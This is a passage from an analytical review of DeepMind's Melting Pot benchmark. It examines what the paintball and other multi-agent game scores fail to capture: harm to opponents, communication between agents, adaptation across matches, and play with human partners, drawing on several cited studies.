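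Prosocial agents often earned less than selfish agents when they played with strangers, but the strangers tended to earn more. The main test score leaves out this benefit.

Leibo and colleagues did not apply the measures to zero-sum games, where they consider the effect on the bots negative by definition. More precisely, the bots' average adds no information to the focal score. If a focal team scores $R$, the bots average $-R$. If a lone agent scores $R$, three bots also get $R$ and four get $-R$, so the seven bots average

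$$\frac{3R-4R}{7} = -\frac{R}{7}.$$

The lone V-MPO agent that scored −55.4 therefore left the bots with an average of 7.9.

The equality measure $Q$ would be no more useful. Teammates always have the same return, and the losers' negative returns count as 0, so $Q$ is just the fraction of the bots that are on the winning team. In the lone-agent tests, it would be 3/7 if the agent's team won and 4/7 if it lost.

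Paintball scores therefore can't show whether a team uses more force than it needs. One team might shoot only opponents between it and the flag, while another hunts down everyone it can find. If both win by five captures, they get the same score. Spawn camping, which means shooting opponents as they re-enter the game, also raises a team's score if it works, however unpleasant human opponents would find it.

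Counting what players do during a match would reveal some of this. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, did so in their own version of King of the Hill, which has two players on each side and isn't part of Melting Pot. They compared three types of agent:

- a hand-written set of rules
- a language model that chooses among four trained skills for each player
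- a single policy trained on the whole game

A player can knock out opponents more often than it is knocked out and still win few matches. The single policy knocked out about two opponents for every time it was knocked out, but it won fewer than a fifth of its matches against each of the other types. The hand-written players were knocked out about two and a half times for each opponent they knocked out, yet they beat the single policy in 72% of matches. Melting Pot's games already record events such as one player zapping another, because DeepMind used those events to train bots, so researchers could report similar counts for paintball.

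Testing whether agents would cooperate with the other team when both teams benefit would require different rules as well as counts, because both teams can't benefit in a zero-sum game. For example, every knockout could also take one point from each of the eight players. Two evenly matched teams that caused 60 knockouts between them would then average −60 points per player, while teams that left each other alone and held the hill for equal periods would average 0. Both teams would benefit from a truce, and the bots' average would no longer mirror the focal score.

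Predator-Prey already allows a more useful comparison, because its players have separate rewards and one side's gains needn't equal the other's losses. For a lone focal predator, researchers could measure the average return of the other predators with and without it. This would show whether it helped its allies or merely took their prey. An average over all the bots wouldn't show this, because it would also include the prey.

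### Fixed colours, harmless fire and no messages

Paintball players can tell teammates from opponents by colour. In the 2022 scenarios the focal agents are always red, so an agent that had learned to play well only as red would not score lower for it. Repeating each test with the colours swapped would easily fix this.

Paintball agents never have to work out whom to trust. Other Melting Pot games vary in how much players can tell about each other. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, each player keeps its own colour for the whole episode, so others can remember whether it cooperated. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, all players look alike, and in Hidden Agenda, the crewmates don't know who is on their side.

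They also can't hurt their teammates. An agent can fire constantly without checking whether a teammate is about to cross its line of fire. That would be a serious fault in most real teams, especially with strangers, whose movements are harder to predict. Among the suite's team games, Predator-Prey comes closest to testing this, since predators can eat one another. For the Alley Hunt scenario with five focal predators, Agapiou and colleagues warn that the predators should resist eating each other, because a smaller group leaves gaps that prey can escape through.

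Agents in Melting Pot's paintball games can't talk to their teammates, as humans normally would. Leibo and colleagues describe communication and language as the largest area of research missing from the 2021 suite, and see no reason why others couldn't add it.

*CoDreamer* (2024) gave agents a way to communicate in four Melting Pot games, including Daycare and Cooperative Mining, and they performed better with less training than similar agents that couldn't communicate. But they communicated only with agents they had trained with. Messages that agents invent together in training may be private conventions, like the hints in Hanabi, and mean nothing to a stranger. A useful test of communication with strangers would need a message channel, and either bots that share a language with the focal agents or enough time for both to learn one.

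### One match in one game

Because agents can't train during a test, they can adapt only through their memory of the current match. Leibo and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents handle strangers without further learning, so the scores don't reflect whether an agent that plays badly at first would become an excellent teammate by the tenth match.

The bots don't train during the test either, so the focal agent has to do most of the adapting. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume the same in their own tests, where the other players follow a fixed scheme whatever the learner does. Human teammates would learn from experience, and they might more easily learn to play with an agent that has simple, predictable habits, but the present scores don't measure this advantage.

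An agent's score also applies to only one game. Leibo and colleagues explain that a policy generally can't be used in a different game because what players see and can do may differ. But the two paintball games share their painting rules, and the scenarios don't test whether an agent that learned to work with a team in one could do so in the other.

Some evidence suggests that broad training can teach this kind of general skill. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge range of computer-generated tasks, and report that this helped the agents cooperate with new partners on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents in their foraging game still formed private conventions when the location of the goals varied. The range of tasks may explain the difference,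 because an agent can keep the same habits when a goal moves, but probably not when the whole problem changes. Melting Pot's scenarios can't settle this because they never combine new players with a new game.

### Human players

Melting Pot's designers wanted agents to cope with unfamiliar players "who may well be human", but every unfamiliar player in the scored scenarios is a bot. Leibo and colleagues do provide programs that let people try some of the games with a keyboard.

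Researchers have good reasons not to treat bots as substitutes for people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found that agents trained by self-play or in a group adapt too closely to their training partners and don't generalise well to humans. DeepMind trained its Melting Pot baselines in groups too. Training agents with a model of human behaviour can help, but it requires a lot of data from human players, which is slow and expensive to collect.

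Hösch and colleagues show how misleading matches between programs can be. Besides playing their three types of agent against one another, they had 15 people play against each type. The table gives the percentage of matches that the agents in each row won:

| | Against hand-written rules | Against language model with skills | Against single policy | Against human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | – | 51.5 | 72.2 | 13.3 |
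| Language model with skills | 46.4 | – | 67.0 | 25.6 |
| Single policy | 16.8 | 19.2 | – | 1.1 |

The single policy won nearly a fifth of its matches against the other programs but only one of 90 against people. The hand-written rules and the language model were almost equal when they played each other, but the language model won about twice as many matches against people as the rules did. This second difference is less certain because it is only 11 matches out of 90, and the same 15 people played all of them. People played only as opponents in this study, so it doesn't show which agents would have made good teammates for them.

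People may also respond to things that Melting Pot's bots ignore. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the other, all the other players looked the same and their recent cleaning was not shown. Groups cleaned much more and collected more apples in the first condition. They mostly took turns cleaning the river, and groups that did this more tended to earn more.

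Learning agents reproduced this pattern only after the researchers gave them a concern for reputation. An agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and about one fifteenth as much for cleaning more than the average by the same amount. Like the people, these agents cleaned more when they could tell one another apart.

The people in this experiment played only with one another, so it doesn't show how they would treat an artificial teammate. But it does point to a gap in the scored tests, because an agent could do well with all the bots in the 2021 Clean Up scenarios without ever earning a good reputation. Some of those bots always clean, some never do and some take turns on a fixed schedule. The rest respond to how many others are cleaning, but not to which ones.
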